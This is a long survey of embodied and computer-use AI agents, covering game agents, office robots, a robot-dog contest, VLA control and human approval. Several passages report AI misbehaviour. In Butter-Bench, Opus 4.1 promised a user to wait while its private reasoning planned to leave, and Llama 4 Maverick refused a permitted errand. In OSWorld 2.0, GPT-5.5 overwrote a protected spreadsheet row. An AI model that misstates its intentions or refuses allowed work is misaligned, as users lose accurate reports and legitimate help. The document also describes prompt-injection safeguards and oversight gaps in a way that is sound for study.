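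The loop also involves no physical forces or wear. A mouse pointer has no weight, a button on the screen offers no resistance, and the thousandth click works like the first. The agent therefore doesn't need the fast inner control loops that keep a robot's arm steady. It only has to give the coordinates, and the operating system moves the pointer there.

In return, researchers can record every screenshot and command and give each agent its own copy of the computer. *OSWorld 2.0* stores the contents of its imitation websites as structured text that researchers can edit, save and reset. Several agents can use the same website at once without changing one another's data. A robotics laboratory can put a cup back in roughly the same place after each trial but cannot restore the room, the motors and the cup exactly.

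### SIMA 2 in game worlds

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that controls a character in three-dimensional games. The agent is a small Gemini model that the SIMA Team trained further, mostly on recordings of people playing. It receives only the picture a player would see from the game, and it uses the same controls. It can also reason in text and talk to the user. When a user told it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red one and walked there.

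| | Agent in *OSWorld 2.0* | SIMA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Senses | Screenshots | Recent video frames |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard, sometimes through code | 96 keys, mouse clicks and mouse movements |
| Timing | Most screens wait for the next action | The game continues while the model computes |
| How researchers judge success | Final state of files and web records | Game state, text on the screen, or five human raters |
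| How to restore the surroundings | Reset the virtual machine and websites | Reload a saved game |

In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players. The comparison somewhat favors the agent because the players had the same time limits, some as short as three seconds, and lost time to slow connections and awkward controls. They did better without the limits, particularly in combat.

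The team also tested SIMA 2 in games that were new to it. In Minecraft, it completed tasks of 26 out of 50 kinds, while SIMA 1 completed tasks of only two kinds. People playing for the first time succeeded in about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample from ASKA, a Viking survival game. The team warns against comparing these figures directly with the agent's, because people failed mostly by running out of time, while the agent failed by exploring badly.

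SIMA 2 can also practise without human demonstrations. In the game ASKA, one Gemini model proposed tasks and another watched videos of the agent's attempts and scored them from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The agent then trained on these scored attempts. It passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks at first and eventually passed all of them. Because the scores came from a model of the same family as the agent, both could misunderstand a task in the same way, and a failure could be scored as success. But in a separate trial, with a person giving the instructions, a trained version got much further through the game and built a shelter within an hour.

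To move its character, SIMA 2 holds down a key, and the game engine (the software that runs the simulated world) moves the limbs and keeps the character upright. The agent doesn't sense weight, contact or loss of balance. Its virtual body therefore gives it a location and a viewpoint but poses almost none of the control problems of a physical body. Reloading a saved game undoes any damage from a fall, and nothing wears out unless the game's designers programmed it to.

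The SIMA Team suggests that an agent might one day use the same skills to control a physical robot through keyboard and mouse commands. Its evidence so far is that SIMA 2 could find its way around realistic-looking scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates explorable worlds. Those scenes test whether the agent can recognise unfamiliar places, but not whether it can handle physical objects such as a wet glass.

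### Does intelligence need a body?

Researchers argued about the value of software worlds long before language models could use them. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made "situatedness" and "embodiment" the two cornerstones of a new approach to AI. He wanted researchers to start with simple but complete robots, comparable to insects, and work up to more complex ones. A University at Buffalo summary of his theory, *Brooks* (2003), includes his advice to "use the world as its own model", meaning that a robot should keep sensing its surroundings instead of relying on a detailed internal description.

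Brooks had two main reasons. The first, as CogSci Summaries explains, was that robots of the time reacted too slowly to change, because they sensed the world, built a model of it and made a plan before acting. The second, given in an MIT OpenCourseWare course sheet, was that language and problem solving must be easy compared with moving around and surviving, because they took hardly any time to evolve. Brooks also opposed simulated worlds, because he thought researchers' intuitions about their own minds would too easily mislead them there. His MIT colleague Marvin Minsky held that simulation could teach researchers nearly everything a real robot could, at far less cost.

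Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepted that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that there are limits to what a creature without concepts can do. Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, accepted that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but challenged the need for robots because he considered operating systems and databases real enough. Software agents, or "softbots", were cheaper to build and test, and they avoided physical problems that he regarded as peripheral. His group's work on a softbot for the UNIX operating system had led to questions about how to plan with incomplete information and how to mix planning with action.

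By 2026, language models without bodies were producing expert-level work in mathematics and coding. This refutes the view that every intelligent system must begin with physical sensing and acting of its own. A defender of Brooks could reply that the models inherited the results of human experience from text written by people with bodies. That may be true, but anyone who makes this reply gives up his practical advice to build robots first. SIMA 2 was developed in the reverse order, starting as a language model and later learning to move a character.

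Brooks's claim about which skills are hard has held up better. Without training on game actions, the small Gemini model succeeded in 3.2% of tasks in SIMA 2's training worlds, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%, even though the team put considerable effort into the prompts. However, further training brought the small model close to human scores without a physical body, so the low figures mainly reflect a lack of practice. The training also lowered the model's scores by about 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test, relative to its starting scores. Brooks's complaint about slow reactions also applies to the agent that clicks where a pop-up used to be.

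Etzioni was right that software is a good place to study planning. Many failures in *OSWorld 2.0* come from unstated information or plans that needed revision, which are similar to the problems his softbot raised. He was less right to treat the mechanics of perception as a side issue, because timing and precise vision turned out to matter on a screen too. Results in mathematics, coding and games don't show whether a model can manage force and balance, and they provide little evidence of how well it would perform in even a simple robot.

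### What would a software agent's body be?

Participants in the dispute assumed that everyone could tell which systems had bodies. Kushmerick (1997), in *Software Agents and Their Bodies*, took up the harder question of what a software agent's body would be. Lessons from physical bodies are difficult to apply to software because a program has no obvious skin, size or location.

One could define a computer-use agent's body as everything through which it senses and acts: the screenshots, the mouse, the keyboard and the accounts it can log in to. Such a body is easy to change. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that gives an agent typed operating-system commands as well as mouse and keyboard control. With these commands, the same model can inspect hundreds of files without opening a window. Under this definition, a password that gives the agent access to a new account also extends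 its body, and can do so more than a better camera would.

The channel an agent uses also affects the mistakes it makes. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code and direct file operations, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these and the visible interface. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approved purchases. The visible interface is slower, but its forms and warnings can prevent some errors.

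### Approval, pausing and rollback

At 10 seconds each, a person would need 80 minutes to approve Opus 4.8's average of 482 tool calls, almost as long as a skilled person needs to do the median task. Developers therefore have agents ask for approval only at certain points. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* describes two optional safeguards for business customers. One asks the user to confirm sensitive or irreversible actions. The other stops the task when it detects an indirect prompt injection, an instruction hidden in a web page or document to hijack the agent. Google also recommends running the agent in an isolated environment with strict limits on its access.

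Selective approval works only if someone can recognise the dangerous action. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent uploaded a project to a shared code repository without noticing that a file contained a secret access key. An "Upload the project?" prompt would have given the user no reason to refuse. The prompt would have had to show the upload's contents, and the user would have had to read them. Watching the screen can also miss actions, because the agent bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the 216 attempts checked.

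Pausing is safer for a software agent than for a walking robot, which may fall. But pausing stops only the agent, so an online auction continues, a booking may expire, and colleagues may act on a half-edited document. If each step contains a batch of actions and the software checks for a stop request only between steps, the agent may also carry out several more actions before it pauses.

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier saved state. It works perfectly for SIMA 2 because the saved game contains everything the agent has changed, and it works in *OSWorld 2.0* because the team controls the websites as well as the computer. On an ordinary computer, a backup can restore a deleted file but cannot retrieve an email from the recipient's inbox or make someone forget a password. After a leak like the one in the repository task, the owner has to cancel the key and issue a new one as well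 as delete the upload, because others may have copied the key. Rollback can also erase good work people have done since the last save.

An agent without a body therefore has fewer ways to cause harm, but the harm can be just as serious. Several of the benchmark's imitation websites handle insurance claims, visa applications and payrolls, where a mistake on the real site could leave somebody without medical cover or a month's wages. In 2026, AI agents also gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems. The most dependable protection is to let the agent prepare an action but require a person to complete it. For example, the agent can fill in a payment form, but only a person can release the money.

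## Language models given simple robots: Butter-Bench and Project Fetch

A language model can control a robot by steering it or by programming it. A steering model chooses one movement, looks at the result and then chooses the next, so the robot has to wait for the model before each movement. A programming model writes code that reads the sensors and commands the motors. The robot can then react much faster than the model could, but only in ways that the code provides for.

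Two small experiments show these arrangements separately. In Butter-Bench, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models on practical jobs, had models steer a wheeled robot around an office. In Project Fetch, Anthropic first studied how much its model Claude helped people program a four-legged robot, and later had Claude program it alone.

### Steering a robot with a tray

Companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind divide a robot's work between a language model that plans and a VLA that turns each step of the plan into movement. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) was designed to test the language model alone, so it used a robot too simple to need a VLA. The robot, a TurtleBot 4, is a small wheeled machine with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. Its built-in software draws a map, tracks the robot's position, plans routes and avoids obstacles.

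At each step, the model receives the latest pictures and map, reasons in text and picks one action from a list. It can drive a set distance, turn by a set angle, go to a point on the map, take a photo, wait, return to the charging dock, or exchange messages with people on Slack, a workplace chat service. To find a parcel by the door, the model might look up the door on the map, send the robot there, take a photo, drive 20 cm closer and message the user.

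The robot takes a picture at the start and end of each movement and every second in between. In the published logs, the language model receives these pictures with the report that the movement has finished, so it can use them to notice a mistake but not to stop it partway. The robot's own software handles more urgent tasks, such as avoiding a chair.

The six tasks all belong to one errand, which is to bring somebody butter. Each of six models attempted each task five times.

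| Task | What success required | Average of the six models | Best model | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Leave the dock, go to the exit and find the parcels there | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Infer | Say which package probably contains butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice absence | Realise that the user has left their desk, then ask or keep looking | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait | Wait until the user has taken the butter, or promise to | 10% | 20% | 67% |
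| Plan | Reach the kitchen in moves of no more than 4 m | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Whole errand | Collect the butter, deliver it and dock within 15 minutes | 27% | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest overall among the models, at 40%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 37%, GPT-5 30%, Gemini ER 1.5 27%, Grok 4 23% and Llama 4 Maverick 7%. Humans averaged 95%. Each model made 30 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 12 times to Opus 4.1's 11, so a repeat could easily reverse their order. The gap between the models and the humans is much less likely to be due to chance.

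Only three people provided the human scores. They used the same tools through a web page and weren't told the tasks or the layout of the office beforehand. In its post about the project, *LLM robots can't pass butter*, Andon Labs stresses that they sat at a computer and steered the robot just as a model would. Their advantage therefore didn't come from nimble hands or a direct view of the room. They still had trouble with the waiting task. Sharrock and colleagues give the human success rate on it as 67% in their results but 50% in their discussion of limitations, where they concede that the messaging set-up was hard for people too.

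### Arriving is not delivering

In the absence task, the user asked the robot to bring the butter but had moved away from the desk marked on the map. The model could pass by asking where the user was or by continuing to look, but it failed in all 30 attempts.

The models treated the job as finished once the navigation software confirmed that the robot had reached the right coordinates. They could have used the camera pictures to check whether anyone was there to take the butter, but they didn't. The computer-use agents that missed a manager's new message made a similar mistake.

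The models showed the same habit in the waiting task. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its dock six seconds later. In its one successful run, Opus 4.1 promised the user that it would leave once they had taken the butter, but its private reasoning mentioned only waiting for "a brief moment" before leaving. The promise was enough to pass, so the models' 10% score may be too high.

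Sharrock and colleagues attribute these failures to poor social understanding. That may be right, but a model that equates arrival with success would produce the same scores without any social deficit, and the tasks don't distinguish between the two explanations. The difference matters because a simple rule, such as "before leaving, check that the person has the item", might stop a model from equating arrival with success, while poor social understanding would show up again in every new situation.

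Extra training for robotics did not help. Gemini ER 1.5 is Google DeepMind's model for embodied reasoning, which is reasoning about space, objects and actions on a robot's behalf. It matched Gemini 2.5 Pro at finding parcels and identifying the butter, but did worse at planning a route and at waiting, and it failed all five attempts at the full errand. In three of those attempts it asked too many questions, although its instructions discouraged them.

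This result is weaker evidence against such training than it looks. Google has not said whether it built Gemini ER 1.5 from Gemini 2.5 Pro or from the smaller and faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's response times resemble Flash's. If Google started from Flash, the result compares a small model with robot training to a larger one without it. The training could then have improved the small model even though it still scored lower than the larger one.

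### Falling down the stairs

During testing, models twice sent the robot down a staircase. At first they had not been told what kind of body they were controlling, and one model treated the stairs as an ordinary route. The models began to avoid stairs once the instructions mentioned wheels. Sharrock and colleagues point out that this fix won't work well for more complicated robots, because nobody could list all of their limitations in advance.

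The later failures had a different cause. Models often mistook stairs for a ramp or some other surface. Even a model that had recognised that stairs were dangerous for a wheeled robot went over the edge when it drove closer to take a warning photo, because it couldn't control small movements well enough.

A drive command specifies a distance, which the model has to estimate from a picture. An error of 20 cm is harmless in the middle of a room, but if the robot is supposed to stop 10 cm short of a step, the same error sends it over the edge before the model gets another picture. The models could have used more cycles to move in short steps and check a new picture after each one, as a person does near a ledge, but apparently they did not do this reliably.

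Llama 4 Maverick made the opposite mistake and refused to fetch butter because it had no arms, although its instructions explained that people would put things on the tray.

Keeping track of direction was another weakness. To get a better view of a shopping bag, Opus 4.1 turned the robot 45° to the right and lost sight of the packages. It then made two 90° turns to the left, so the robot ended up facing 135° to the left of its starting direction. The model said it was lost and gave up. Sharrock and colleagues counted this as a failure, although Opus 4.1 had already identified the right bag as the likely one, and they note that gathering more information before answering is usually a good habit.

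In the planning task, models repeatedly chose points on a straight line to the kitchen, regardless of the walls in between. Opus 4.1 had the best score, 60%, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed it to luck, because the robot had drifted round a corner after several failed attempts and ended up within 4 m of the kitchen.

These scores all come from 2025 models tested on one robot in one office, and no Butter-Bench results for newer models appear to be public. Later evidence about steering comes from other tests with other robots.

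### Programming a robot dog with Claude's help

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day contest held in a warehouse that August. Eight Anthropic employees with little robotics experience were randomly split into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet and its own knowledge. Each team had to get its Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, to bring a beach ball back to a patch of artificial grass.

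The teams began with the manufacturer's controls, mainly to get used to the robot. They then had to connect their own computers to it, read its camera and laser scanner, and write a program that let a person drive it. In the last part, the robot had to find and fetch the ball with nobody driving.

Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There were several ways to connect, and some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude believed one false claim and abandoned the easiest method, and it still had no connection by lunch. The organisers eventually gave it a hint. The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the other team finished six.

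The team without Claude was faster at some tasks, including writing its driving program once it had a camera feed and working out how to track the robot's position. But its program showed the driver occasional still images, while the other team's streamed live video and was much easier to use. The team with Claude also wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects.

The result comes from one contest between two teams. The participants used Claude every day at work, so losing it probably disrupted the team without it more than it would have disrupted people who had never relied on it, which may have widened the gap.

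### Claude alone

Before the contest, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the work unaided, but the model got stuck connecting to the robot. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the exercise with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human programmers. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction, approved the model's commands and gave permission to start each new task. Opus 4.7 did the rest through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets a model write and run software.

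| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that all completed | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| All five tasks that Ilie and colleagues timed | Did not finish | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

On the four shared tasks, Opus 4.7 was almost 38 times as fast as the team without Claude and 19 times as fast as the team with it. It quickly picked a good way to connect, and much of its code worked the first time. It chose an outdated method for recognising the ball but worked around the problem.

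Most of this gain is in software work. The robot stands still while a programmer looks for the right connection, and the feedback comes from error messages and data on a laptop. Computer-use agents work in the same kind of loop, except that here a failed connection does no harm and the model can try again at once. According to Ilie and colleagues, Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, so the progress came from general improvement.

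The times are hard to compare because Opus 4.7 had three trials and each human team had one. The human teams worked in August 2025, when the best available Claude was Opus 4.1, so nobody knows how fast a team with Opus 4.7 would have been. The timed tasks excluded the part in which a person had to steer the robot to bring the ball back. The robot's built-in controller operated its legs, so the model never had to keep it upright. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It published the failures along with the successes, but no outside laboratory has yet reported the same experiment.

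### Why the ball did not come home

Opus 4.7 could detect the ball, walk the robot round behind it and knock it towards the starting point. It could not bring it back. To see why, it helps to go through what a successful fetch requires:

1. Find the ball and the direction of home.
2. Walk to the far side of the ball, so that the ball lies between the robot and home.
3. Push it gently.
4. See where the ball is actually going.
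5. Work out how the error relates to the last push.
6. Move to a new position, push differently and look again.

The first three steps can run as a fixed plan, but a small error in the push becomes a large one at the destination. Suppose the ball has a radius of 20 cm and the robot's leg strikes it 3.5 cm to one side of the centre line. Ignoring friction, the ball leaves about 10° off course and misses its target by half a metre after 3 m. The robot can't realistically make the first push accurate enough to avoid needing a second.

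People who drove the robot by hand managed the remaining steps after some practice. They saw the ball drift, connected the drift with what they had just done and adjusted. Ilie and colleagues write that people excel at this kind of closed loop, and that Opus 4.7's attempts were poorly controlled by comparison.

A program can make such corrections much faster than a person, but the programmer first has to decide how large each correction should be. That depends on how the ball rolls on that particular floor when the robot pushes it, which the programmer can learn only by running the robot, measuring what happens and revising the code. The task therefore has two feedback loops, a fast one inside the program and a slow one in which the programmer learns from each failure. In the slow loop, Opus 4.7 learned easily from error messages but less well from a ball rolling the wrong way.

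Steering would not have solved the problem either, because the ball would have rolled well off course before a large model could respond to a new picture.

The human programmers also failed at this stage. The 2025 team with Claude got its robot to find the ball and push it around, but not to retrieve it. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the task was possible with that robot and its sensors. Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that Claude models of mid-2026 could do the same with more time and better supporting software, but they hadn't shown this when they published.

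### What a year of progress changed

The two experiments used different robots and tasks, so their results can't show how much of the difference comes from steering and how much from programming. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison by connecting the same models to robots in several ways, mostly in simulation.

Controlling a legged robot's joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second. Without extended reasoning, the models managed one every 2.5 to 5 s, which was 200 to 400 times too slow, so the team paused the simulation while each model produced its next command. Even then, Opus 4.6 could keep the simulated robot dog balanced but couldn't get it to stand up. Short programs written by the best models controlled the joints better than any model did directly. Programs by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview kept the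 dog balanced for nearly two seconds, which the team considered long enough to show stable balance.

The models did better still when they used a ready-made walking controller and only had to send it a speed and direction. Berman and colleagues gave them eleven navigation tasks and combined the results into a score out of 100. Opus 4.6 scored between 38 and 40, depending on how much reasoning it could do, and Mythos Preview's best score was 54.

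Newer models were better at recovering from failure. In simple problems such as balancing a pendulum, old and new models mostly started about equally badly, but the new ones improved far more over later attempts. Newer models were also better at reading spatial detail from pictures. Older Claude models did better with a written description of the scene than with the image, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly better with the image.

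Newer models did not always score higher, however. Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by 24 points at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, but it scored only 3% at finding another route when invisible walls blocked the way, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6.

Models in this study still lost track of where they were. A compass reading of the robot's heading in degrees improved navigation in every configuration tested, while most of the extra visual aids helped little. This fits Opus 4.1's confusion over the shopping bag in Butter-Bench, where a heading might have helped the model more than another photo. On a physical Go2, none of the models could complete a loop of the office corridors. Some didn't recognise an opening as they passed it, and others wrongly concluded that they had already turned.

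The models remained especially weak at planning without feedback. In one task, the model saw a map of a corridor and had to write out the whole sequence of movements in advance. Practice runs helped on a short L-shaped corridor, but neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever succeeded on a longer course, even after twenty practice runs. The models had apparently learned one sequence of moves rather than a general method for turning a map into movement.

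Direct steering has advanced quickly since then. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports tests by Robocurve, an independent robot evaluator, in which models steered a robot arm without a VLA. Claude Fable 5 put a block into a bowl in 5% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 95%. Astra still paused for seconds at a time between movements, including when it directed a humanoid robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, as Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports.

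Performance depends heavily on the kind of task. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, Astra briefly topped a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks because it excelled at those that need some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with tasks that need precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack, and a few more of these could have put another model first.

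Robocurve also ran an experiment that moved Astra partway from steering to programming. The model had to stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. With the original controls, each command required a new response from the cloud. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that modified controls let the model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. Success rose from 5 out of 10 attempts to 10 out of 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rates precisely, but the model was the same in both conditions, so a test of the model alone would have missed the improvement.

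Anthropic's *Project Pilot* is the clearest evidence of progress in programming. Andon Labs asked 15 models to write software for a small drone to find and follow a particular person in an office. It split the job into five parts and compared the models' software for each part with software its own staff had written with the help of AI. In the best of ten simulated runs, Claude Fable 5 reached the staff's standard in four parts, but its average run did so in only three. The remaining part was to build a three-dimensional model of the office from video, where the best score was about 47% of the staff's standard. On the real drone, errors in the office model carried over into navigation, and the drone flew into a wall that Fable 5's software had identified as a doorway.

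Andon Labs ran the benchmark without giving Anthropic access to it, so it is more independent than Project Fetch. But it covered only one floor plan, slow flight and a few people.

### Approving a program before it runs

Steering lets a supervisor judge a specific command at every step. In a set-up like Butter-Bench, a person could check the command "drive forward 30 cm" against the latest photo and refuse it if there was a staircase ahead. This would slow the errand, but the robot already spends much of its time waiting.

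But the supervisor has to look at the picture as well as the model's explanation, because a wrong explanation can seem reasonable on its own. In one of Berman and colleagues' trials on the physical Go2, Opus 4.6 correctly identified a small rubbish bin but concluded that it was to the left of a crosshair drawn on the picture and therefore out of the way. The bin was directly in front of the robot, which walked into it, caught a leg and dragged it for a couple of metres before the team stopped the robot.

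A person who approves a robot's commands reviews much less of what it does once a program is running by itself. If a researcher approves the command that starts a ball-fetching program, and the program sends the robot ten speed commands a second, a two-minute attempt contains 1,200 movement commands that the researcher has not approved individually.

The researcher could read the code before running it, which can reveal an excessive speed, a missing time limit, or no instruction to stop if the camera fails. But at 10 seconds a line, reading Opus 4.7's 1,045 lines would take nearly three hours, while the model completed all five tasks in 12 minutes. In practice, the researcher would skim the code or run it unread.

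Even one short command can be hard to check for safety. During the 2025 contest, the team with Claude told its robot to walk forward at 1 m/s for 5 s, although the other team's table was less than 5 m away. The robot headed for the people sitting there until the organiser grabbed it and switched it off. Anthropic attributes the mistake to human arithmetic. An approver could have caught it only by multiplying the two numbers and knowing the distance to the table. The command was open-loop, and a program that checked the laser scanner as the robot walked could have stopped it without anyone doing the calculation.

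Other errors appear only after the person has given approval. The same team trained its software to recognise its green ball, and the software worked in testing, but the robot had trouble finding the ball on the green artificial grass. Likewise, code that flies a drone through a doorway looks reasonable, and becomes dangerous only when the drone's map shows a doorway where there is a wall.

Protection against these errors needs to work while the program is running. A speed limit of 0.3 m/s would have reduced the 5 m dash to 1.5 m. A time limit, an automatic stop near obstacles and a person with a switch would each catch some of the remaining cases. The limits should be in a part of the system that the model's code cannot change, or the same programming error could remove them.

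Anthropic expects growing pressure to drop human approval as models become more reliable. It compares robots with coding, where people at first approved nearly every action and within months let models work for long periods with little intervention. But a collision, unlike many coding errors, may be irreversible. Average performance also matters to an operator considering dropping approval, because in the drone tests it was about six months behind the models' best runs.

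## Household robots run by vision-language-action models

Folding a shirt takes a long series of small movements by two arms at once. These movements are hard to program, and a large language model is too slow to choose them one by one. Companies such as Figure, Nvidia and Physical Intelligence therefore use vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movement.

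Physical Intelligence released the vision-language-action model π0.5 in 2025. According to Construction Physics, an engineering newsletter, it has become widely used, although the company now has more advanced models.

### From camera image to movement

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model run on two types of wheeled robot. Each has two arms with simple two-finger grippers, a body that moves up and down, and four cameras. The model controls 18 or 19 channels, depending on the robot.

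Suppose someone tells the robot to put the dishes in the sink. The model first uses the instruction and the images to generate a short next step, such as "pick up the plate". It then combines this step with the latest images and the positions of the robot's joints to produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future movement targets. This second stage doesn't use the original instruction, so if the first stage picks the wrong object, the arms may skillfully carry out the wrong step.

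*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) uses π0.5 with chunks of 50 targets spaced 20 ms apart, so each chunk covers one second. On the wheeled robots, a simple controller drives each joint towards its current target. No other software plans the path or checks it for collisions.

The model produces the chunk by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a usable output in small steps. It starts with random numbers in place of all the targets and repeatedly applies

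A(τ + 1/n) = A(τ) + (1/n) · v(A(τ), o, τ)

A is the chunk, and o is what the robot senses. The progress variable τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished chunk) in n steps, and v is the network's estimate of how the chunk should change. If the random value for one joint is −0.2 and a good target is 0.6, the ideal v is 0.8, and each of ten steps adds 0.08. π0.5 takes ten steps, and at each one it revises v and updates all the targets together. Engineers mix recorded human demonstrations with noise and train the network to predict the change that leads back to the demonstration.

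Starting from random noise is useful because a task often has several good solutions. If half the demonstrators reached round a vase on the left and half on the right, a model that learned the average of their movements would reach straight into it. With flow matching, different starting noise can lead to different complete movements that each avoid the vase.

Black, Brown and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robot put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, and many of these jobs took two to five minutes. They report consistent success, but their score gives partial credit, so moving half the dishes earns about 50%. The robot also had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, sometimes blocked its camera's view of a spill with its arm, and could stray from its task to open and close the same drawer several times.

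### When the world changes during a chunk

Usually, the robot carries out the first 25 targets of a chunk, which takes half a second, and then pauses while the model computes the next chunk. In tests by Black, Galliker and Levine, the computation took 76 ms and the network connection added 10 to 20 ms. If someone moves a cup just after the camera takes a picture, the robot keeps following the old targets for nearly 0.6 s before it takes another picture. It then needs about 0.1 s to compute a response. A cup sliding at 10 cm/s would have moved almost 7 cm by then.

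An obvious improvement is to compute the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one, but the two are hard to join. The old chunk may take the arm over an obstacle while the new one, computed from a slightly later picture, takes it underneath. Switching suddenly makes the arm jerk, and averaging the two plans may steer it into the obstacle.

Black, Galliker and Levine's solution, real-time chunking, joins the old and new chunks much as software repairs a damaged photograph, by filling in the missing part to match the rest. The robot carries out the first few actions in the new chunk's time span before the model finishes generating it, so the method keeps those actions as they were in the old chunk. It then generates the rest of the new chunk to follow on smoothly. Actions shortly after the fixed part have to stay close to the old plan, while later ones can depart from it more.

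If a chunk has 50 actions and the robot starts a new chunk every 25 actions, the old plan covers the first 25 actions of the new chunk, and the last 25 are new. With a delay of six actions, the first six have a weight of 1, meaning that they must match the old plan. The method's formula gives a weight of 0.88 to the seventh action, 0.19 to the sixteenth and almost zero to the twenty-fifth.

The team compared this method with two others on six real tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. One alternative paused between chunks, and the other averaged overlapping chunks. The team ran 480 trials, which took 28 hours of robot time, and added delay to imitate a larger model or a distant server.

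| Added delay | Total delay with real-time chunking | Real-time chunking | Pausing between chunks | Averaging chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 6 actions (120 ms) | Highest throughput, but not by a statistically significant margin | Lower throughput | Able to run |
| 100 ms | About 11 actions (220 ms) | No loss, and significantly ahead | Throughput falls | Shaking triggers the robot's protective stop |
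| 200 ms | About 16 actions (320 ms) | No loss, and significantly ahead | Throughput falls further | Shaking triggers the robot's protective stop |

Throughput here means the share of a task that the robot completes per unit of time. Real-time chunking was faster even after the team subtracted the other method's pauses, because the robot made fewer mistakes and retried less. Real-time chunking also had a large advantage in the candle task, the only one in which the robot couldn't try again. Each combination of task, method and delay had only ten trials. All three researchers work at Physical Intelligence.

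The method improves the smoothness of the robot's movement more than its reaction time. With a delay of six actions, a new camera image cannot affect the arm for 120 ms. If the robot starts a new chunk only every 25 actions, it can still take up to 620 ms to respond to an event. Starting a new chunk as soon as the last is ready would cut this to 240 ms. In simulated throwing, catching and balancing tasks, more frequent updates always helped.

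Later work has refined the join between chunks of actions. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) describes a version that uses only the frozen actions as a guide and trains the model to continue from them, but the underlying delay remains. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that the problem grows as developers use larger models and as delicate tasks require more commands per second.

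### A planner, a VLA and a balance controller

π0.5's robots have wheels, so they stay upright even if the model pauses. A humanoid robot can't wait for the next chunk to recover its balance. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid with three layers, each of which sends commands to the one below.

| Layer | Job | Published rate | Time between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2, the planner | Interprets the scene and the instruction, and sets the next goal | None for Helix 02; 7–9 Hz for the first Helix | 110–140 ms at the earlier rate |
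| System 1, the VLA | Turns the goal and all the sensor readings into targets for every joint | 200 Hz | 5 ms |
| System 0, the balance controller | Follows the targets while handling balance and contact | 1,000 Hz | 1 ms |

The planner's rate comes from *Figure Helix*, an unofficial summary of the 2025 model, and may not apply to Helix 02.

When the robot carries bowls to a counter, the planner sets the goal but does not specify each footstep. System 1 coordinates the arms and legs, using cameras in the head and palms and fingertip sensors that can detect a force of about three grams. System 0 keeps the robot balanced if the bowls shift.

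System 0 is a small network with 10 million parameters that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure trained it in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments to imitate over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. The network is easier to extend to new movements than the old code was, but engineers can't inspect it line by line.

Figure's main evidence is a film in which the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher for four minutes without help. It performs 61 actions, including closing a drawer with its hip and lifting the dishwasher door with its foot when its hands are full. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company didn't give an error rate or say how many attempts the film took. The dishes were plastic, and it is unclear how the robot would cope with a different kitchen.

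### HomeBody: a humanoid without a VLA

The middle layer may not always be necessary. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Stanford and Caltech in which GPT-6 Astra directs a Unitree G1 humanoid by calling ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down and opening a drawer. Each skill reports its result, so Astra can change its next decision after a failure. The skills also make small corrections and retry on their own.

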